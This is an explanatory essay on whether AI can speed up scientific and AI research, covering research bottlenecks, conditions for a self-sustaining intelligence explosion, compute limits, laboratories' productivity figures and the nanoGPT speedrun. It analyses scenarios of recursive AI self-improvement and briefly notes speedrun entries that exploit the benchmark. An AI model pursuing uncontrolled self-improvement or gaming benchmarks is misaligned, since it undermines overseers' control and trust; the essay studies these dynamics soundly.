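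His limits are a little higher than Amdahl's law suggests, because a laboratory can move money between tasks. Labour takes about two-thirds of research spending in rich countries, which leaves a third for machines, buildings and materials. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would be 1.5 times faster under Amdahl's law. But the laboratory could also spend the money it saved on the slower tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. That second factor depends on whether money can speed up the slow tasks, and it often can't when the slow task is waiting.

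The result changes a great deal once AI also takes over work that people now do. With machines still infinitely productive, and people left with only the remaining tasks, Jones's formula gives these limits:

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

To speed up research tenfold, AI has to take over about half of the tasks that people do now, no matter how productive it is. Past that point, automating more tasks helps more than making AI more productive. If AI takes over 80% of those tasks, a tenfold rise in machine productivity is roughly enough. These limits are optimistic, since they assume that microscopes and particle accelerators become infinitely productive along with the AI.

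### Whether research really works like this

How much an improvement in one stage of research raises overall productivity depends on how the stages combine. If productivity were the product of its stages, making one stage ten times better would make the whole ten times better, with no ceiling. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, uses this form, multiplying question generation, idea generation, design and testing. He adds that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole. In his formula, that is true of a stage that barely works, because multiplying by a number near zero gives a result near zero. But a stage that merely stays the same doesn't cap the gains from the others, whereas with a harmonic mean it would.

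Benjamin Jones supports the harmonic mean with a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They looked at hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found bottlenecks in all of them, with the median field close to the harmonic mean. However, they compared different combinations of people, so it is an assumption that the same average holds when machines replace people.

Jones's historical evidence is more direct. Inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Computing also transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of its research tasks, partly because new tools create new work for people. This evidence is fairly convincing for tools that do one thing, but less so for a system that could take on most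 of a researcher's tasks. Under Jones's own formula, such a system could have a very large effect.

He suggests measuring the shares instead of guessing at them. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, breaks the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at the time of his paper scored 21%, a figure that is now out of date. An average score can also mislead because it treats all tasks as interchangeable, whereas errors in 5% of a rocket's design can keep the whole rocket from working.

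Jones's multiples describe the growth rate just after AI improves, and he acknowledges that the effect is smaller in the long run if progress gets harder. To show that modest gains matter, he points out that productivity growth of 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% would make living standards about 50 times higher in 150 years. But if β is 3 for the US economy and there is no crowding, a one-time 44% speed-up of research, enough to raise growth from 1.8% to 2.6% at first, eventually leaves productivity only about 13% above its old path.

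### Proofs, laboratories and clinical trials

The limits differ greatly between fields because they depend on which tasks remain slow. Benjamin Jones expects that superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. He thinks the acceleration may be modest in fields where experiments are a large part of the work, such as drug development and particle physics.

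Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. An AI system can propose a proof, find out where it fails and try again, without waiting for an experiment or a referee. The remaining work is to decide which theorems are worth proving and to make sure that the formal statement means what its author intended. These are small parts of the work today, but they could easily become the slowest parts if proofs come to take little time to produce.

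Even some fields that don't need a laboratory require more than thinking. An economist who uses confidential US census data needs approval from the Census Bureau, access to a secure data centre and another review before releasing any results. AI can write the analysis code much faster, but the economist still has to wait for approval. Publishing is slow too. Blekhman notes that finding scientists willing to review a paper can take months, and that revisions can take years.

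In laboratory biology, part of the delay is the time living things take to grow, which varies widely. Some bacteria double every twenty minutes if they have enough nutrients, so an experiment that needs 30 generations takes about ten hours. AI could analyse the results and plan the next experiment in minutes, so a series of such experiments would go quickly. A study of ageing in mice would take much longer, because the mice have to age before researchers can get results.

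Drug development involves many steps in sequence. For a cancer drug, researchers first look for a mutation that drives the cancer and work out the structure and function of the protein involved. They then need a compound that disrupts the protein without too many side effects, and they test that compound in cells, in animals and then in people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, made one of these steps far faster. Benjamin Jones argues that this alone doesn't speed up the search for drugs very much.

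Clinical trials are the hardest to speed up, because some measure outcomes over a fixed period. A trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes at least five years after the last patient joins, and more intelligence can't shorten that wait.

The same problem arises across diseases. Somebody cured of cancer may still die of heart disease or develop dementia. So even if AI greatly sped up research on one disease, people would live much longer only if research on the others sped up too. Benjamin Jones similarly argues that industries that improve slowly hold back overall economic growth.

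### Making the slow steps faster

AI could also speed up the slow steps themselves. Suppose a drug project needs two years to find a compound and eight to test it. If AI finds the compound instantly, the project still takes eight years and is only 1.25 times faster. If AI only halves the testing time, the project takes six years and is about 1.7 times faster. If AI does both, the project takes four years and is 2.5 times faster.

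Better experimental design could get the same information out of fewer experiments. Simulation could rule out bad candidates before anybody makes them. Automated laboratories could run through the night, with robots doing work that now waits for a technician. Charles Jones includes robots of this general kind in his fast-growth scenario. In clinical trials, researchers could sometimes measure an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see who survives.

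Robots, simulations and early signs don't remove every limit on how fast testing can go. Robots can't make cells divide faster. A simulation is only as accurate as the biological knowledge built into it, and for a disease that nobody understands, that knowledge has to come from experiments. An early sign is useful only if it predicts the outcome patients care about, and showing that it does may take a separate long trial. How much AI can shorten testing therefore probably depends on the disease.

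A field can also produce more without any project getting shorter. If AI finds a hundred good compounds instead of ten, companies can test them side by side, provided there are enough laboratories and patients. If the compounds are better, fewer trials will fail. More drugs then arrive each year. This helps least when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, because the time they take then adds up.

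Formal models lead to much the same disagreement. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. Tadepalli considers the case where automated tasks speed up quickly but the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly. Those tasks then take up more and more of the effective cost of research, until they limit the rate of progress and growth slows.

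Automating a slow step can produce continuing gains as well as an initial one. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) found that, in tasks across key sectors of the US economy, the productivity of machines had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. A task that a machine takes over can then keep improving at the machine's rate. If AI took over one slow step after another, research effort would keep growing faster, which a higher growth rate requires.

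The two sides mainly disagree about timing. Charles Jones thinks growth could explode, but slowly, because the vast majority of the weak links must be removed first. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, Bayesian Investor accepts much of his reasoning but expects automation to come earlier and growth to be far faster as a result.

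## When AI speeds up research on AI itself

A better language model can help build its successor. If each new model adds enough to research effort, AI research could keep accelerating without anyone hiring more people or buying more chips.

A training method that needs half the usual computing power, for example, lets a laboratory train a more capable model on the chips it already owns. That model writes more of the laboratory's code and runs more of its experiments. The added research effort leads to further training methods, and the cycle repeats.

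In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if a machine could design even better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this doesn't follow, because the training methods still to be found may be harder to find than the ones already in use. Progress would then accelerate only if the models' help grew faster than the difficulty of finding new methods.

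### How strong the loop has to be

We can work out how much help that takes using the Jones equation from the previous section. The growth rate of A is R^λ ÷ A^β, where A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. People and chips stay fixed, so R can rise only if the models get better.

Now let A rise by 1%. Capability rises by c%, where c is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Each 1% of extra capability raises research effort by e%, where e is the elasticity of effort to capability. So R rises by e × c per cent. The top of the fraction, R^λ, then rises by λ × e × c per cent, while the bottom, A^β, rises by β per cent. The growth rate goes up if the top rises by more than the bottom:

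λ × e × c > β

Dividing by β gives the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use:

(λ/β) × e × c > 1

The condition multiplies the return to research, λ/β, by the two elasticities. For example, suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time.

| Product | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
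| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the bottom row, doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about three and a half years. This is impossible, so the elasticities must fall at some point.

### Putting numbers into the condition

On a steady path, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that efficiency triples every year. The staff of the leading laboratories and the world's supply of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1.

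For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Across past models, doubling the training compute has added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add the same. In their units, where capability is the exponential of the ECI score, this makes the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency about 6.5. (The choice of units doesn't affect the result, because a different choice would change both elasticities in opposite directions.)

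Nobody has measured how strongly research effort responds to capability. That leaves:

1 × ? × 6.5 > 1

The missing number has to be at least 0.15, which means that a model scoring one ECI point more than its predecessor would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

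Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure by starting from February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new and studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product roughly 0.56, close to the top row of the table. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to raise research effort nearly twelvefold.

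### Which numbers are weak

The fourfold gain is the least reliable number here. It comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with a model called Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

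Even an accurate answer would cover only what people produce, which is just one part of research effort. If pay makes up a third of research spending and each input counts in proportion to its cost, quadrupling what people produce raises research effort by about 60%, or only 3% per ECI point. The calculation also mixes two models, because the staff were rating Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

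So 9% is probably too high as an average, but the current gain per point may differ from the average. Cunningham and colleagues think a point of ECI now adds more to research than it used to, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17% a point, which is above the threshold.

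They also suggest a way to estimate the missing elasticity without relying on anyone's impression. Older estimates of how developers can trade training compute against running costs imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of the model. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the elasticity. Even at 30%, that share would have to be half for the elasticity to reach the threshold, and the laboratories don't publish it.

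The return to research is also uncertain, and errors here could make the estimate too high or too low. The table keeps the assumption that effort triples every year and changes only the estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
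| 3-fold (the figure above) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all methods, newest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

Pretraining is the main stage of a model's training. All of these growth rates are published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. With the newest, even 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this growth would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

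In a note for METR, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The calculation is useful mainly for showing what researchers would have to measure, and one new estimate could change the answer of "not yet".

### Narrow accelerations and growth spurts

For the loop to work, models only have to get better at AI research. They don't have to improve in the broader abilities that matter for the rest of the economy, so Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is possible.

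One reason to expect this is that some work is much easier to check. A program can time a piece of training code automatically, so a model can try many changes and keep the ones that help. Nobody can score a new research direction that quickly. Broad abilities may also depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But it might not stay narrow, because a system optimized only for benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to update its weights while in use, and either would help with many other tasks.

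A growth spurt can occur when AI speeds up only part of building a model. Suppose training involves two processes that cost $50 million each, AI improves only one of them, and the loop starts with a product of 1.5. As that process gets cheaper, it makes up less of the total cost, so each further improvement helps the next model less. Once the process costs $25 million, its share of the total has fallen from half to a third, and the product has fallen to 1. The acceleration then ends, with the total cost down by only a quarter, and it can resume only if AI starts to improve the other process too.

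Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent's first speed-ups cost little, but its progress had roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns to human labour declined much less, with each 1% of extra speed costing about $2,500. The agent's results come from a single run, so they show that a plateau can happen but not where it usually occurs.

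More recent models might get further before they stall. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training, since the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

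### If AI did all of the research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers a later stage, when AI systems can do everything that human AI researchers now do. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to run an automated researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, and research effort doubles. The two elasticities then multiply to 1, so progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1, regardless of what an ECI point is worth.

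They estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, the midpoint between eight months from studies of training and four from an informal analysis of running costs. They conclude that software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which would put the return above 1. The most advanced systems could then improve dramatically within months on the same chips.

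Tadepalli compares the published estimates of this return. The central estimates run from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, and all but one of the ranges extend to 1 or below. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes the figures for three areas of AI, 1.2 to 1.9, as a sign that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, though it notes that the data are limited.

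The 1.89 comes from Ho and Whitfill, who put little trust in it. In a 2025 post for Epoch AI, they argue that the data can't settle the matter. They measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, but language models also rely on ideas from other fields. For example, the residual connections in today's models (shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network) draw heavily on work on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for software, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

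When they measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, their inputs implied a return of about 0.96, just below the threshold. That method leaves out academic researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's staff, so including them would raise the return again.

Even with better data, the model itself may fail. Jones designed it for economies whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year, but here they might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. With enough AI researchers, the equation allows almost unlimited progress in five minutes, although real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. The model also treats smarter AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI, but a million copies of a weak AI might achieve very little.

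Tadepalli addresses this last problem by separating two kinds of improvement. AI has to take over the tasks that people still do and also get cheaper to run. If it only gets cheaper, the remaining human tasks limit progress, while taking over more tasks without lowering running costs means the same chips have to cover more work. Each kind of improvement has its own return, and both returns have to be above 1. He estimates 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for running costs.

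The second figure barely passes, and small changes in the inputs reverse the result. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other input.

All of these estimates hold the supply of chips fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, let it grow. In their model, AI also speeds up research in other sectors, and the extra output pays for more research. When AI does all software research but only 5% of research elsewhere, growth in their simulation becomes infinite within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and the result still requires full automation of software research.

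Forethought, a research organisation, also expects these wider loops to be stronger. It estimates a chance of about 50% that software alone could sustain an acceleration, about 65% for better chip technology alone, and about 80% for making more chips. These are judgements, but the order makes sense because building more factories doesn't require ever harder ideas. The chip loops would probably be slower, though, because factories take time to build.

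### Whether computing power is the limit

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments. If ten times as many of them share the same chips, each can run only a tenth as many experiments. They might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully, or they might spend most of their time waiting.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses laboratories' spending to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power. Computing power has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If firms responded by shifting their spending towards chips, that suggests that one input can replace the other. If they needed both in fixed proportions, the number of chips per researcher would hardly have changed. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the ratio of chips to researchers responds to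 their relative price. If it is above 1, enough research labour can make up for scarce chips, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 yearly observations. The estimate was 2.58, which means thinking could replace computing power quite easily. But frontier models have grown enormously, so an experiment near their size now uses much more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a firm could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. A fixed supply of chips would then rule out self-sustaining acceleration, unless research somehow got easier as it advanced.

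The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most firms' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. They say their results should be treated with caution.

In a middle case, scarce chips slow research without stopping it. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. If each input counts in proportion to its cost, they would have to divide all their estimates of the return by three. That would lower the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and leave none of the estimates above 1.

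Eth and Davidson think there are ways round the limit. Better algorithms have made experiments need less computing power in the past, so the same chips could run more and more of them. This works if small experiments are informative, but not if an experiment has to be nearly as large as the best model's training run, because the laboratory will use the better algorithms to make that run more powerful too. Whitfill and Wu note that efficiency gains leave the number of frontier-sized experiments unchanged. Much therefore depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones.

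Earlier research estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains from the most important innovations didn't carry over unchanged from small scale to large. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the innovations of that period, and added published estimates for those they couldn't test. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

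Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The biggest innovation was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a fairly easy performance target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the largest models of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Together with a better balance between model size and training data, the transformer accounts for 88% of the reconstructed gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

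If future gains are like this, holding the number of chips constant would also slow algorithmic progress. A laboratory would get less out of each new method and might miss the best ones, because they would look unremarkable in small tests. This also makes the factor of 6.5 in the calibration less reliable, because it assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as more computing power does. With a fixed number of chips, they might raise it less, so each ECI point would have to add more than 15% to research effort.

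The result isn't certain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated to training runs that used many thousands of times more computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analysed published models, found that changes in how performance improves with scale had contributed very little to progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, notes that gains that depend on scale may be larger for developers with more computing power. A laboratory that stopped adding chips when it already had a great many might therefore still have a lot to gain.

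The past may also be a poor guide. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers developed methods for ever larger models because they expected to have ever more chips. With a fixed supply, researchers or the AI systems doing the work might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. That is a reasonable hope, but nobody has tested it at a frontier laboratory. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover. That would provide much better evidence than spending records.

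### What the laboratories measure

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. These figures show how quickly the work is changing, but none of them is the missing elasticity.

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value. Reviewing the code has become a bottleneck, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

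Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues list this result among the best evidence for an acceleration, but it covers only moments picked because the researcher had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

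Anthropic has also let Claude run a whole project, which tested whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the performance gap between the two models they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents did very well on a well-defined problem, but people had chosen it and written the scoring rules, so the project gives less evidence about whether the agents could have found a problem worth solving. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

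The broadest measure covers all of Anthropic's work on developing its models. According to Tadepalli, it divides that work into 378 task categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks AI has automated.

A measure of this kind shows who does the work, not how fast research advances. If AI took over a quarter of the work and did it instantly, and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.33 times as fast.

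The 100-fold rise in coding models' share of OpenAI's research compute is harder to interpret. It suggests that the company finds the models very useful, but compute is an input to research. If progress in algorithmic efficiency hasn't sped up to match, the rise is evidence that the return to research is falling.

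## How one discovery opens up or uses up others

Each discovery leaves one fewer to make, but it may also make others possible. The return to research combines these two opposite effects in one number. Economists have modeled both, and AI engineering is a good field for testing the models because many of its records are public.

### Ideas that combine

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) treats new ideas as new combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. Ten ideas form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of ideas more than quadruples the number of pairs.

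Suppose a laboratory has twenty ideas, which form 190 pairs, and can test 38 pairs a year. Ten of the pairs would work, but nobody knows which. If the laboratory picks pairs at random, it will find about two that work in the first year. Those two become new ideas that can combine with the original twenty and with each other, which makes 41 new pairs. The laboratory then ends the year with more untested pairs than it started with.

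This is why *Recombinant Growth* argues that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to come up with ideas than by their ability to turn a great many possible ideas into usable ones. How fast they do this depends partly on how much they spend on research, a decision that Tsur and Zemel (2006) added to the model in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*.

In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) apply the idea to AI, treating it as a way to predict which combinations are worth testing. Suppose an AI system ranks the 190 pairs in the example and six of the ten good ones are in its top 38. By testing those 38 pairs, the laboratory finds six new ideas instead of two with the same number of tests, and those six make 135 new pairs.

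Prediction can help only up to a point. With a perfect ranking, researchers would find all ten good pairs in ten tests. Once nearly every test succeeds, the only way to go faster is to run more tests in the same amount of time, and AI doesn't necessarily make each test quicker.

A growing supply of combinations doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because good combinations may be increasingly rare. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) models both effects together. Suppose each further step up in quality is half as common as the one before, so that finding it takes twice as many combinations. If ideas can combine in groups of any size, each new idea doubles the number of possible combinations. Each new idea then provides enough combinations for about one more step up in quality, so progress is steady even though the number of combinations grows exponentially.

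### Ideas that get used up

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from the opposite picture. A robot and a person are picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheap and quick, but it can only reach the low branches. The share of apples left on the tree is:

apples left = q × e^(−aA − hH) + (1 − q) × e^(−hH)

Here q is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and e is about 2.718. A and H are the amounts spent on the agent and on people, while a and h are the rates at which each unit of that spending finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

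Suppose the agent can reach half of the apples and is ten times as fast as people per unit of spending (q = 0.5, a = 10, h = 1). The table compares spending everything on the agent with spending everything on people.

| Units spent | Cleared by the agent | Cleared by people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 44% | 20% |
| 0.44 | 49% | 36% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |

At first, the agent picks five times as many apples as people do for the same money, because it is ten times as fast on the half it can reach. After 0.22 units of spending, it has picked eight-ninths of that half, and the next bit of money would achieve the same whether spent on the agent or on people. With a larger budget, it is therefore best to spend 0.22 units on the agent and the rest on people.

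People alone would have needed 0.59 units to clear 44%, so the agent saves a lot of money. But doubling its running time clears only about 5 points more. People could have cleared those 5 points for 0.09 units, less than half of what the extra agent time costs. This is what Cunningham and Shetty mean when they write that two agents are not as good as two humans, even if one agent is as good as one human.

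Now suppose a new model can reach three-quarters of the apples. The agent quickly picks most of the additional quarter of the original apples, then stalls again. People then continue as before, picking the same percentage of the remaining apples for each unit of spending. Each model generation therefore causes a jump in the level reached, but the pace between jumps stays the same. The mathematician Terence Tao expects something similar for open mathematical problems, with a few more solved each time the models improve.

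This differs from models in which better AI multiplies research effort and speeds up everything that follows. The difference may be hard to see in practice, though. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth, partly because new AI models and better tools for running them arrive often. In their model, a fast average pace would last only as long as each new AI model could reach something its predecessors couldn't.

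### Whether a discovery adds new results

The two models differ in whether they assume that a discovery adds to the results somebody can reach. In the apple-picking model, the tree is fixed from the start. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that each human discovery opens up room for discoveries by agents, and say that they assume this away. In Weitzman's model, every success adds to the ideas that can be combined next.

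Many cases lie between these extremes. Suppose 100 results are within an agent's reach, and each discovery brings half a new one within reach on average. The first 100 results lead to 50 more, those lead to 25, and the agent eventually finds 200 in all. If each discovery opens up 0.9 new ones, the total is 1,000. If each opens up one or more, the agent never runs out.

That average probably depends on the kind of discovery. The answer to a single question usually helps with only a few related questions, while a new tool can combine with almost every problem in its field. A microscope, for example, lets biologists look at anything small, including things nobody had thought to ask about.

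In AI, an optimizer is such a tool. It is the rule for adjusting a model's weights at each step of training. A better optimizer can help with many different models and reduces the compute that later experiments need. It can also make older tricks pointless, so even a tool uses up some existing possibilities.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is a public log of the nanoGPT speedrun that shows which discoveries led to others. Contributors compete to train a small language model fastest to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The first entry, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

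In April 2026 METR published a classification of these records by the depth and origin of each idea, made with the help of an AI coding tool. Techniques imported from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques 3 times faster, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply to roughly the total speed-up. Most of it therefore came from using up a stock of ideas that already existed elsewhere. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

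That early invention was an optimizer called Muon. Like older optimizers, it keeps a running average of recent adjustments to the weights, but it evens out this average so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Muon cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Adopting a new software library called FlexAttention later gave a larger gain, about 30%.

Muon stands out for how much people have built on it. The next record came from improving Muon, and another from spreading its calculations across the chips. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have also adopted it. Muon itself combined older ideas. Jordan traces its central step to a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had suggested using a matrix method from 1933 to run an older optimizer called Shampoo. Other details came from a similar speedrun for image recognition. Muon, the deepest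 early discovery in the ledger, therefore fits Weitzman's account well.

The NanoGPT speedrun has also seemed to run out of improvements before. The record time stalled near three minutes until July 2025, then fell by another 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 ideas behind that fall, none of which saved more than about four seconds.

The cost of progress is harder to interpret. For a July 2026 study, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from its code. Up to about record 19, when most ideas were imported, a 1% speed-up took about $200 of labour, not counting the work of inventing the technique. The cost then rose to the $2,500 or so mentioned earlier, or about 16 hours of work, and stayed roughly the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

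A flat trend in the hours required is consistent with new ideas appearing as fast as contributors used up old ones. The two contributors did describe opposing forces, since their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas had become harder to find. But a flat trend is also consistent with the apple-picking model, in which people clear a constant percentage of what is left for each unit of effort. The hours are rough, and the language model's estimates matched the contributors' own only weakly for the six records that METR could check.

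Four of the 77 records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, credit an AI agent alongside a person. Two made training about 1.2% and 0.9% faster by using quicker library calls and by merging two operations on the chip. Another included discovering that the software had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. These records are weak evidence about agents in general, because recent human records look much the same and nobody knows how many failed attempts or how much human guidance the four involved.

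A larger AI entry followed in June 2026. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. The company claims state-of-the-art results on three benchmarks, including one for the training speed of small models. According to Wang (2026), the system cut the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, an improvement of about 3% that would take a person nearly 50 hours at METR's estimated rate. The size of the improvement alone doesn't show whether the changes were deep enough for others to build on.

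A trick that speeds up this small model may do nothing for a large one. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* calls the speedrun a "model organism" for algorithmic progress, but notes that it misses effects that depend on scale and that some entries exploit the benchmark. Some ideas from the speedrun do carry over to larger models, including Muon.

### Agents that search on their own

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training code of nanochat, his small language model project. His setup, called autoresearch, gave the agent one chip and about five minutes per training run. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

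The agent could run some 35 trials for every success because each trial took so little compute. Most of the changes that worked adjusted existing settings, and a few only changed the random seed, which sets the model's random starting weights. Karpathy wrote that the improvements were real and that he hadn't found them himself, but that they weren't groundbreaking research yet.

Karpathy had already drawn heavily on other people's discoveries. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he said that many of the latest improvements to nanochat came from the speedrun. With them, he could train a model that beat GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original.

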